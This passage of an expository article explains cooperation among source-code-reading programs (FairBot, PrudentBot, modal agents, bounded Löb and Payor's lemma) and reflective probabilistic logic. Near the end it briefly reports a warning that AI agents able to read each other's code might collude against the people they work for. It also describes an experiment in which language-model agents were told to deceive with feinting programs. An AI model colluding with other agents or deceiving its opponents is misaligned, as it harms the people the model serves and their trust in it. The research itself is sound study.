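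Löb's theorem thus applies to defection as well as cooperation, making provable whichever statement the programs act on. Two FairBots cooperate because they act on proofs of cooperation, and two CupodBots defect because they act on proofs of defection. What each program does when it finds no proof doesn't affect the outcome, because the proof exists in both cases. The same mechanism is harmful in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent acts on a proof that the $10 is worthless.

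When FairBot plays CupodBot, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove this for programs with any limit on proof length, settling an open problem. They use a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically, so swapping the names of the actions in any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. If FairBot and CupodBot both cooperated, the swap would show that they both defect, and vice versa, so they must take opposite actions. FairBot is unexploitable, so it must be the one that defects.

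### Why PrudentBot needs a stronger system

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. It gets 2 from this match and could have had 3.

Barasz and colleagues argue that FairBot's refusal to exploit a trusting opponent may seem admirable because it is too tempting to think of such opponents as people. In their deliberately silly example, you have a cold and must decide whether to go out and infect your friends. The virus could mutate and make you so ill that you would go to the hospital and perhaps start an outbreak there, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks they owe it the favor of infecting their friends. If the virus could predict its host's behavior, though, one might well negotiate with it.

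PrudentBot is designed to tell these opponents apart. It adds a second test, which involves DefectBot, a program that always defects.

```
PrudentBot, given the code of an opponent X:
    if PA proves "X cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "X defects against DefectBot", cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. The first test makes PrudentBot unexploitable.

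PA would be too weak for PrudentBot's second test. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves from DefectBot's code that DefectBot defects, so it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates only if PA were inconsistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove but PA+1 takes as an axiom. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against FairBot and, for the same reason, against other PrudentBots.

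With PA+1, FairBot passes the second test, and PA can verify that it does. PrudentBot's rule then reduces to cooperating if PA proves that FairBot cooperates. This is the same rule FairBot uses, so □A → B and □B → A hold again and both cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate in the same way. Using PA+1 for the first test as well would bring back the original problem, because whether PrudentBot defects against DefectBot would then depend on the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove.

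PrudentBot can cooperate with more opponents, and remain just as safe, if its second test uses a stronger system. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. This agent is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. But its defection against DefectBot depends on the consistency of PA+1, so PrudentBot cannot prove this defection and defects against the agent. A PrudentBot with PA+2 in its second test would cooperate with it.

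Agents of this type can't avoid some test with a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that an agent that considers only what the opponent does to it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, also cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot and CooperateBot look the same to such an agent because FairBot provably cooperates with any agent that provably cooperates with it. The choice of DefectBot for the test still seems arbitrary. One reader of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* calls it "a little hacked", since what matters is whether the opponent would defect against you if you defected.

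### Modal agents and their fixed points

Working out each match by hand soon becomes tedious, so Barasz and colleagues translate the agents into Gödel-Löb provability logic (GL). Its formulas contain only letters for sentences, the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if", the falsehood ⊥, and □. Its axioms beyond ordinary logic are D2 and the internal version of Löb's theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, and its rules include D1. D3 follows from these. Every theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA if we replace its letters with sentences of arithmetic and read □ as provability in PA.

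A modal agent is an agent whose action is fixed by a GL formula about its opponent's actions, toward the agent itself or toward simpler modal agents. The formula may mention the opponent's actions only inside a □, so the agent responds to what PA can prove about the opponent. If X(Y) stands for "X cooperates with Y", the two main examples are:

- FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot)
- PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot))

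The second □ in PrudentBot's formula expresses provability in PA+1, because PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that PA's consistency implies it. CooperateBot and DefectBot are also modal agents. CliqueBot is not, because it can treat two opponents differently when their code differs, even if they always act alike, and no modal agent does that.

When two modal agents meet, each one's action depends on what is provable about the other's. If p states that the first agent cooperates, substituting one agent's formula into the other's gives an equivalence p ↔ F(p), where p occurs in F only inside a □. The fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, applies to such equivalences. It guarantees a formula H that does not contain p and for which GL proves H ↔ F(H). This solution is unique up to provable equivalence in GL. The Stanford Encyclopedia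 of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* says the theorem shows that self-reference is "not really necessary", because we can replace the self-referring sentence with an ordinary one. For example, Gödel's sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬□p, and the solution is ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent.

Without the □, a match may have several solutions or none. Two programs that each cooperate if and only if the other does could both cooperate or both defect. If one of them instead did the opposite of what the other does, no pair of actions would satisfy both rules. The □ removes both problems, so the outcome of a match between modal agents depends only on their formulas.

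### Working out a match world by world

Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* explains a quick way to find the solution. Imagine a row of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every formula is true or false at each world, with one special rule for □:

□φ is true at world n if φ is true at every world with a number lower than n.

No world comes before world 0, so every formula that begins with □ is true there, even □⊥. We can think of world 0 as a nonstandard model in which PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. At world 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at world 0. So PA is consistent from world 1 on, PA+1 is consistent from world 2 on, and so on. PA proves a formula about a match if the formula is true at every world, and PA+n proves it if the formula is true at world n and every later world.

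For FairBot against itself, the equivalence is p ↔ □p. At world 0, □p is true, so p is true. At world 1, □p is true because p is true at world 0, so p is true there too, and the same happens at every later world. Each □ depends only on worlds that we have already filled in, so every value is determined and the solution is unique.

The table shows where "the first program cooperates with the second" is true.

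| Match | Solution | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and up | What the first program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot with FairBot | always true | true | true | true | true | cooperates |
| CupodBot with CupodBot | always false | false | false | false | false | defects |
| PrudentBot with DefectBot | □⊥ | true | false | false | false | defects |
| PrudentBot with CooperateBot | □□⊥ | true | true | false | false | defects |

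PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, which is possible only if PA is inconsistent. The solution is therefore □⊥, which is false from world 1 on. Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's first test succeeds at every world. The second test succeeds only if PA+1 proves that CooperateBot defects, which is possible only if PA+1 is inconsistent. The solution is therefore □□⊥, which is false from world 2 on. So PA+1 can prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, but proving that it defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2.

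The last column gives the value each row settles on. If PA is sound, then PA, PA+1 and the rest are all consistent, and the consistency of each one rules out one more of the early worlds. Every row settles because a formula that begins with □ can change only once, from true to false, and an agent's rule contains finitely many such formulas. Barasz and colleagues wrote a program that calculates these outcomes, and Duclaux and colleagues report that Berns has since formalized the theory of modal agents in the proof checker Lean.

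### No best agent

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, but worse against the agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. FairBot and that agent cooperate with each other, by Löb's theorem, while PrudentBot and that agent both defect. No program can be best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Barasz and colleagues hoped that modal agents might allow a more useful standard of optimality, since such agents cannot react to arbitrary details of code, but they found three obstacles.

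Modal agents can reward or punish other agents for how they treat third parties. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against PrudentBot, because PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. In general, if two modal agents act differently toward some modal agent, then there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

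JustBot shows a weakness in judging agents only by their matches with modal agents. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same test, so the two treat every opponent alike, and no modal agent can treat them differently. But an ordinary program can cooperate only with FairBot's exact code. JustBot cooperates with that program and gets 0, while FairBot gets 2. JustBot is therefore exploitable, but matches with modal agents alone could not rank FairBot above it.

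For a number K, WaitFairBot cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with WaitFairBot. "PA+K is consistent" is false at worlds 0 through K, so WaitFairBot defects at those worlds, just as DefectBot does. If a modal agent defects against DefectBot from some world on, and K is larger than that world's number, then WaitFairBot never cooperates with it. The agent's move at world K depends only on WaitFairBot's moves at lower worlds, which are all defections, so the agent defects there. Everything PA+K proves is true at world K and later, so PA+K cannot prove that the agent cooperates. FairBot already fails in this way when K is 1, whereas CooperateBot achieves mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot for every K.

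Barasz and colleagues think that nobody should expect to meet TrollBot or JustBot in practice, and that PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents that would arise naturally, but they could not turn this into a precise standard. A later commenter on Arbital's *Modal combat* thinks there is probably no deeply useful form of optimality for modal agents, and favors studying decision theory with logical inductors instead.

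### Several ways to cooperate

The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one outcome in which both players cooperate. In many games, the players could agree on any of several outcomes, which they would rank differently. Barasz and colleagues note that agents like FairBot and PrudentBot turn such a game into a bargaining problem, and they leave open how the agents should solve it.

The world-by-world method shows how agreement can fail. Suppose two programs can carry out plan P or plan Q together. Both plans are better than doing nothing, but the first program's owner prefers P and the second's prefers Q. Each program checks whether PA proves that the other will carry out its own owner's preferred plan, then checks the other plan, and does nothing if it finds neither proof. At world 0, everything is provable, so each program chooses its owner's favorite. At world 1, each can "prove" only that the other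 chose the plan the other's owner prefers, so both switch and again don't match. From world 2 on, neither plan is provable and both programs do nothing. If both had checked P first, they would have agreed on P at every world. Löb's theorem confirms an agreement already built into the programs' rules, but it doesn't help the owners choose which plan to agree on.

*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* describes a further problem: modal agents have no equilibrium in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. Every modal agent's choice settles at some world, so for any finite set of modal agents, another agent can wait until all their choices have settled and then make the winning reply to each. This rules out an equilibrium even if the players pick their agents at random, but allowing the agents themselves to randomize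 restores one. With three players, coalitions can also form. If three pirates must divide ten coins by majority agreement, some pair can always gain by taking the third pirate's share.

These results also assume that each program sees the other's true code. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. If each player can change what its program does without changing what the opponent sees, the only equilibrium outcomes without randomization are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. In their experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation. But they and Levine warn that AI agents that can read each other might collude against the people they work for.

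Barasz and colleagues do not conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in real one-shot dilemmas. Agents can rarely exchange source code reliably, and even the versions of these programs that need no oracle might take impractically long to search for proofs.

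## Cooperation with limited proofs, and without Löb's theorem

The FairBot of the last section relies on a halting oracle, so a real version needs a limit on its search. FairBot(k) follows the same rule but considers only proofs of up to k characters. Critch (2016) asked what FairBot(k) does against itself.

Löb's theorem does not settle this, because it guarantees that a proof exists but puts no limit on its length, and FairBot(k) can't find a proof of k + 1 characters. Raising the limit doesn't obviously help, because it also changes the program. A proof that FairBot(1,000) cooperates with itself is not a proof that FairBot(2,000) does, so every version might need a proof slightly too long for it to find.

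A limit on proof length can change the outcome. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give the example of CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that the opponent defects. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

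FairBot(k) cooperates with itself for every large enough k, but most people expect it to defect. It seems to them that the first copy would have to prove that the second proves that the first proves, and so on, and that no finite proof could contain the whole chain. Critch put the question to dozens of specialists, who either answered wrongly or gave invalid reasons. Critch and colleagues later asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% guessed defection after five minutes of discussion in small groups.

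### The bounded theorem

Let □[n]φ state that φ has a proof of at most n characters. The parametric bounded Löb theorem concerns a formula p(k) about a number k, and a computable, increasing function f that eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of log k. Suppose the proof system proves

for every k > k₁, □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k).

Then there is a number k₂ such that the system proves

for every k > k₂, p(k).

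The theorem would be false without a condition like this on f. Writing k in binary takes about log k digits, and a proof of p(k) has to contain k. If f(k) were smaller than that, no proof of p(k) could fit in f(k) characters, so the premise would hold even for a false p(k).

For FairBot, let p(k) be "FairBot(k) cooperates with itself" and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot(k) finds it and cooperates, and the system can prove this for all k at once. By the theorem, FairBot(k) then cooperates with itself for every k above k₂. The same argument, with cooperation and defection exchanged, shows that two CupodBots defect.

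### Counting the characters

The proof follows that of Löb's theorem but keeps a running count of characters. It needs a second limit, g(k), which must outgrow every multiple of log k, and f(k) must outgrow every multiple of g(k). When f(k) = k, g(k) can be the square root of k.

It also needs a bound on the length of a proof that quotes another proof. If φ has a proof of n characters, the system can prove □[n]φ by copying out that proof and checking it line by line. Critch and colleagues assume that this takes at most c × n characters, for some constant c.

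1. The diagonal lemma, with k as a parameter, gives a formula L(k) for which a single proof shows that, for every k, L(k) ↔ (□[g(k)] L(k) → p(k)).
2. Suppose that L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. Adding line 1 for this k turns it into a proof of □[g(k)] L(k) → p(k). The extra cost is a multiple of log k, mainly for writing down k.
3. Quoting the supposed proof of L(k) gives a proof of □[g(k)] L(k), in at most c × g(k) characters.
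4. Together, these prove p(k) in about (1 + c) × g(k) characters, plus a multiple of log k. For large k, that is less than f(k).
5. So for large k, □[g(k)] L(k) implies □[f(k)] p(k), which implies p(k) by the premise of the theorem. By line 1, this means that L(k) is true for every large k.
6. Steps 1 to 5 amount to one proof of some fixed length N. To get L(k) for a particular k, we fill in that k, which adds another multiple of log k. For large k, the total is less than g(k).
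7. The supposition in step 2 is therefore correct for every large k, and step 5 gives p(k).

L(k) refers to its own provability, so one level of quotation is enough and the infinite chain of proofs about proofs never appears. The proof involves k only as a number that has to be written down. If k is a trillion, writing it takes 40 binary digits, while g(k) is a million characters. Even if quoting a proof made it a thousand times longer, step 4 would need only about a billion of the trillion characters available.

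The limit on proof length leaves some slack, so the proof system need not be especially efficient. For one specific system based on PA, Duclaux and colleagues prove that the length needed to quote a proof is at most a fixed power of the proof's own length. The theorem still holds with f(k) = k under this bound, so they do not need to assume that the two lengths are proportional. The proof checker Lean has verified their version.

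### Different programs and unknown thresholds

Critch extends the result from copies of one program to a broad class of agents. An agent with limit k is G-fair if it provably cooperates whenever some proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters shows that the opponent cooperates with it. Here ℓ is the length of the opponent's code, and G is an increasing function that allows extra length for proofs that have to mention that code.

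If A and B are both G-fair, and G grows fast enough to cover the extra length needed to quote such proofs, then there is a threshold r such that A with limit m and B with limit n cooperate whenever m and n both exceed r. The two programs can come from different programmers and use different languages. Their limits can also differ enormously, because a larger n lengthens B's code by only about log n characters, and A's allowance grows to match.

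The agents can also use randomness. Critch and colleagues describe a FairBot that looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For a large enough limit, two such FairBots both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%.

None of these results gives the size of the threshold. It depends on the length N, the constant c and the multiples of log k, which in turn depend on the details of the proof system and the programs. Even Duclaux and colleagues, who fix all the details of their system, show only that a threshold exists. One of the open problems that Critch and colleagues list is to track proof lengths well enough to calculate the limit each match requires.

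Running time is a separate problem. FairBot(k) tries strings in alphabetical order, so the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The theorem doesn't depend on this order. Critch and colleagues point out that if both agents tried the proof of mutual cooperation first, the match would end in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that a FairBot with ordinary proof-search software could cooperate with itself on a retail computer, but they leave open how much two such implementations could differ and still cooperate.

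### Failed searches are harder to prove

A program can easily confirm that another program's proof search succeeded by quoting the proof, but confirming that a search failed can require a longer proof than the search was allowed to consider. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program they call AntiBot, which looks for a proof of up to k characters that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

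If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate and the system would have proved a falsehood. So if the system is sound, no such proof exists, and AntiBot defects. The sentence "AntiBot defects" is then true but has no proof of up to k characters. AntiBot defects only because its search fails, so a short enough proof that the search fails could be extended to the proof just ruled out.

This causes trouble for PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot only if it can prove that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot. The unlimited PrudentBot proves this in PA+1. A PrudentBot with limit k would need a proof of at most k characters that another search of up to k characters fails.

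Such a proof would yield another proof, about k characters long, that the system contains no contradiction of up to about k characters. The system can prove every statement of this kind by checking all the strings, but the resulting proof is far too long. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof that there is no contradiction of up to n characters has at least n^ε characters, for some ε greater than zero. It is an open question whether about n characters are enough. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large k, PrudentBot and FairBot both cooperate if the proof PrudentBot needs fits within k characters, and both defect if it doesn't. The same is true of two PrudentBots.

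### Acting on a conditional

FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues also consider CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation"), which searches for a proof of the conditional "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, because a short proof that both cooperate would also prove each one's conditional, so the bounded theorem applies. CIMCIC also cooperates with FairBot, and it is unexploitable.

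Conversely, DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". Critch and colleagues posed its match with CooperateBot as an easy exercise, with mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues found that this answer is wrong, because for large k, DIMCID defects against every opponent.

Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is vacuously true, and a few more lines prove it. DIMCID finds that proof and defects. So DIMCID defects if there is a short proof that it does, and by the bounded theorem, such a proof exists. The argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does.

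This is the same spurious counterfactual as in the five-and-ten problem. DIMCID defects because of a conditional that holds only because DIMCID defects. CIMCIC uses the same kind of conditional but avoids this problem, because it cooperates when it finds a proof of its conditional. Cooperating makes the "if" part true, so the conditional cannot hold vacuously.

### Payor's lemma

Critch and colleagues were not fully satisfied with the Löbian explanation of cooperation, because the diagonal sentence L has no obvious meaning for the agents. James Payor found an argument that does not use L.

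Payor's lemma: if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". It calls the group trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that the group cooperates if it can prove that it will. The lemma then assumes that the group cooperates if it can prove that it is trustworthy. The proof has six lines, and this assumption is the third.

| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason | In words |
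|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | ordinary logic | A group that cooperates is trustworthy |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | line 1 with D1 and D2 | If its cooperation is provable, so is its trustworthiness |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | premise | If its trustworthiness is provable, it cooperates |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | line 4 with D1 | Its trustworthiness is provable |
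| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 | The group cooperates |

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch applies the lemma to three agents that may use different proof systems. Let E be "all three cooperate", and let □E mean that all three systems prove E. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □E → E. If all three systems prove this, all three agents cooperate, so their rules together imply □(□E → E) → E. This is the lemma's premise, so the agents cooperate. Critch estimates that this argument takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

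The proof of the lemma doesn't use Löb's theorem, since it uses neither a diagonal sentence nor D3. But the agents are still self-referential, because each agent's rule mentions E, which includes that agent's own action. The programmer builds this self-reference into the code by quining, so the proof doesn't have to construct it.

The lemma also produces no new cooperation in PA. By the internal version of Löb's theorem, PA proves □(□x → x) → □x, and the converse is line 2 above. A proof of trustworthiness therefore exists exactly when a proof of cooperation does. For example, Payor's own two-player program cooperates if it can prove "if I provably cooperate, the opponent cooperates". A short argument in the discussion of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* shows that the program cooperates exactly when the opponent provably cooperates, which is FairBot's rule.

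The lemma has the advantage of needing weaker assumptions than Löb's theorem. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that the lemma holds in every normal modal logic (roughly, any logic in which □ obeys D1 and D2). Löb's theorem fails in many of these logics.

One reader of Critch's post noticed that the agents' rule would make an agent cooperate for no good reason if it could prove that no proof of E exists, because □E → E would then hold vacuously. With unlimited proofs this never happens, because a consistent system that contains PA cannot prove that any given sentence has no proof in that system.

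PA can prove that a sentence has no proof of up to a given length, so with limited proofs a program might prove "if my cooperation is provable, the opponent cooperates" only because the "if" part is false. Payor sketches a program that avoids this problem by searching for a proof, at most i characters long, of "if my cooperation has a proof of slightly more than i characters, the opponent cooperates." If the program finds one, it cooperates, and the slightly higher limit leaves enough room to prove that it does. The "if" part is then true, so the conditional is not vacuous. Payor claims that two of these programs cooperate with each other when their limits are large enough, but the discussion contains no full proof.

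Payor also has a more basic doubt about the Löbian argument. Agents should cooperate because they see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it, and Payor thinks a self-fulfilling proof is a poor model of that.

### Copying the opponent

Programs can also cooperate without proving anything. A program can run its opponent's code instead, but two programs that both do this never finish. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program from 2019 that solves this problem with a little randomness.

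```
Grounded FairBot, given the code of an opponent X:
    with probability ε, cooperate
    otherwise, run X against Grounded FairBot and copy its action
```

When two grounded FairBots meet, each runs the other, which may run the first again, and so on. At every level, the program has a chance ε of cooperating without running its opponent. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, after 1/ε levels on average, or 20 if ε is 5%. The program at the last level always cooperates, and every earlier level copies that move.

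The price is that a grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with a defector. With the payoffs used here, DefectBot gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. This is no better than the 2 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 1/2, and two grounded FairBots are then in equilibrium. (Oesterheld's payoffs are slightly different and allow ε up to 2/3.)

Oesterheld shows that any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the grounded FairBot cooperate with each other, even though they do so for very different reasons, and that every such pair is in equilibrium. These results use the versions with unlimited proofs. Because a grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot, PrudentBot has to be changed to accept an opponent that defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ is no more than 1 − ε. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself,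 so it cooperates with none of the four.

| Match | Why both cooperate | Does the proof use Löb's theorem? |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of FairBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot | a proof of cooperation would make them cooperate | yes |
| FairBot or PrudentBot with grounded FairBot | the grounded FairBot copies them, so a proof that it cooperates would make it cooperate | yes |
| CIMCIC with grounded FairBot | "if I cooperate, it cooperates" follows directly from the grounded FairBot's code | no |
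| Two grounded FairBots | the chain of simulations ends in cooperation | no |

So robust cooperation between programs does not require Löb's theorem. The theorem matters when a program needs an unconditional proof about an opponent whose action depends on the program's own. CIMCIC needs no such proof against a grounded FairBot, because it only has to prove that the opponent cooperates if CIMCIC does.

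Oesterheld has argued that simulation takes less computation than searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues reply that a proof search could be faster than simulation if it first tries statements likely to be self-fulfilling. Simulation can also be limited in the outcomes it supports. Tennenholtz showed that programs that compare code can support a wide range of equilibrium outcomes in any game. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), programs that simulate each other can support the same range if and only if they share a source of random numbers.

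### Programs in competition

Reading arbitrary source code has proved difficult in practice. In a 2013 tournament on LessWrong, programs received each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analyzing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents. In the 2026 paper's game, players write their strategies in prose for a language model to interpret.

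Duclaux and colleagues avoid the difficulty by working out each match mathematically. They simulated populations of eight hand-written programs, including FairBot, CupodBot, DefectBot and several that simulate their opponents. Higher-scoring programs became more common, and every random starting population ended in full cooperation. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chose FairBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appeared in all of these equilibria. These results assume that proofs of failed searches are too long to find. When such proofs were assumed to be short enough to find, about 96% of the populations reached full cooperation.

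Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict how a program will behave from its source code. The models were given the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

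In a second experiment, Kimi K2, an open-weight model, wrote Python programs for ten rounds of a game in which it could read its opponent's program from the previous round. Some agents were told to maximize their payoff honestly, and others to deceive where that helped. Direct imitation, which is closer to Oesterheld's approach than to FairBot's, came mainly from the honest agents. Only the deceptive agents wrote programs with feints, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents.

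FairBot's protection against exploitation depends on a sound proof system. These models judge code by reading it, so they don't have that protection. A model that misjudges about one scrambled program in six can mistake a defector for a cooperator, and an opponent that writes its own code can try to cause that mistake.

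## Probabilities about one's own probabilities

A language model that judges an opponent's program by reading it has some degree of confidence that the opponent will cooperate, but no proof. Agents can have degrees of belief about their own degrees of belief. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely may be almost certain that the probability they assign to rain is above 60%. Because Löb's theorem prevents a consistent proof system from proving that whatever it proves is true, researchers hoped that probabilities would let an agent trust itself. They largely do, but the agent can know its own probabilities only to within a margin, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero.

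The idea came from Paul Christiano, who brought it to a week-long MIRI workshop with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the group spent the week proving that one version after another would fail. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found one that seemed like it might work. They published it in a draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013).

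### A sentence about its own probability

Let P(φ) be the probability that an agent gives to a sentence φ, and let T be a theory that the agent takes for granted, such as ZFC. The agent is coherent if its probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, obey three rules:

- If T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If T refutes φ, then P(φ) = 0.
- For all φ and ψ, P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ).

It follows that if T proves two sentences equivalent, they have the same probability. We can picture a coherent agent as spreading a total weight of 1 over the complete descriptions of the world that are consistent with T. P(φ) is then the total weight of the descriptions in which φ is true.

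Now add a symbol for the agent's own probability function to the language. Inside quotation marks, P is this symbol, so P("P(φ) < 1/2") is the probability that the agent gives to the statement that its probability for φ is below one half. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G, a probabilistic version of the liar, with

T ⊢ G ↔ P(G) < 1/2.

Informally, G is the sentence "my probability for G is below one half". If the agent knew its own probabilities exactly, it would give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "P(φ) < a" and probability 0 to every false one. This leads to a contradiction whether P(G) is below one half or not.

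1. If P(G) < 1/2, then P("P(G) < 1/2") = 1. The quoted sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1.
2. If P(G) ≥ 1/2, then P("P(G) < 1/2") = 0, so P(G) = 0.

### Knowing the figure to within any margin

Christiano and colleagues therefore ask for slightly less. Their reflection principle covers every sentence φ, including those that mention P, and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

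If the probability the agent assigns to a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it does. P(G) must therefore be exactly 1/2. If P(G) were below 1/2, the agent would be certain of that, and hence certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. If P(G) were above 1/2, the agent would be certain of that, and hence certain that G is false, which would make P(G) equal to 0.

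The contradiction disappears when P(G) is 1/2. The agent is certain that P(G) is between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower interval around 1/2. But it can't infer from the principle whether P(G) is below 1/2. It gives probability 1/2 to "P(G) < 1/2", because that sentence is equivalent to G. In the descriptions where G is true, P(G) is below 1/2 by an infinitesimal amount, smaller than 1/n for every ordinary number n. Such amounts exist only in nonstandard models. From outside the agent, we can see that P(G) is exactly 1/2 and that G is therefore false.

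The principle also works in the other direction:

if P("a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b") > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

If P(φ) were outside this range, the agent would be certain of that and would give the quoted statement probability 0. So whenever the agent gives positive probability to a statement of this form about itself, the statement is true. PA has no comparable guarantee about its own proofs.

An early reader noticed that the draft's main theorem, as printed, applied only to sentences without the symbol P. An agent that gives every sentence probability 0 or 1 could trivially satisfy that version. But the proof covered the full language, where G rules out such agents.

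### Why such an agent can exist

So far we have only seen that G causes no contradiction. The language contains infinitely many other sentences about P, and a single assignment of probabilities has to satisfy the principle for all of them. The existence proof turns the problem of finding such an assignment into a search for a fixed point.

For any coherent assignment P′, let f(P′) be the set of coherent assignments that describe P′ correctly, meaning that they give probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b" whenever a < P′(φ) < b. An assignment obeys the reflection principle if and only if it describes itself correctly, so we need a P that belongs to f(P).

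The sentence G shows why the principle leaves out the endpoints.

| Value of P′(G) | What an assignment in f(P′) can give G | What it could give G if it had to describe P′ exactly |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| exactly 1/2 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| above 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, an assignment in f(P′) can give G the same probability as P′ does. With exact descriptions, the probability assigned to G jumps from 1 to 0 and never equals P′(G).

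Kakutani's fixed-point theorem generalizes this picture to maps that take each point of a space to a set of points. John Nash used it to prove that games have equilibria. The theorem guarantees that, if the space and the map meet certain conditions, some point belongs to the set the map assigns to it. The conditions hold here for the following reasons.

- **The space is compact and convex.** Each coherent assignment is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each sentence. The space of all such lists is compact, which means roughly that it has no gaps and doesn't stretch to infinity. Coherence is a set of equations that survive taking limits, so the coherent assignments form a compact space too. The space is convex because any weighted average of two coherent assignments is coherent. It is not empty, because any model of T gives one: assign 1 to the sentences true in the model and 0 to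 the rest.
- **Each f(P′) is non-empty.** Take a model of T, and let the symbol P stand for P′ in it. Assigning 1 to the true sentences and 0 to the false ones gives an assignment that describes P′ correctly. It usually differs from P′, which is why we still need the theorem.
- **Each f(P′) is convex.** If two assignments are both certain of a sentence, so is any average of them.
- **The graph of f is closed.** Suppose P₁, P₂, ... approach P, while P′₁, P′₂, ... approach P′, and each Pₙ describes P′ₙ correctly. If a < P′(φ) < b, then a < P′ₙ(φ) < b for every large enough n, so those Pₙ give probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b". In the limit, P does too.

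The last argument would fail with "≤" in place of "<". The values P′ₙ(φ) could approach a from below, so that only the limit satisfied a ≤ P′(φ), and the Pₙ would not have to assign that inequality probability 1.

The space has infinitely many dimensions, one for each sentence, so the proof needs an infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem. A reader discussing *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* found this version in a textbook by Aliprantis and Border.

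### A loophole in Tarski's theorem

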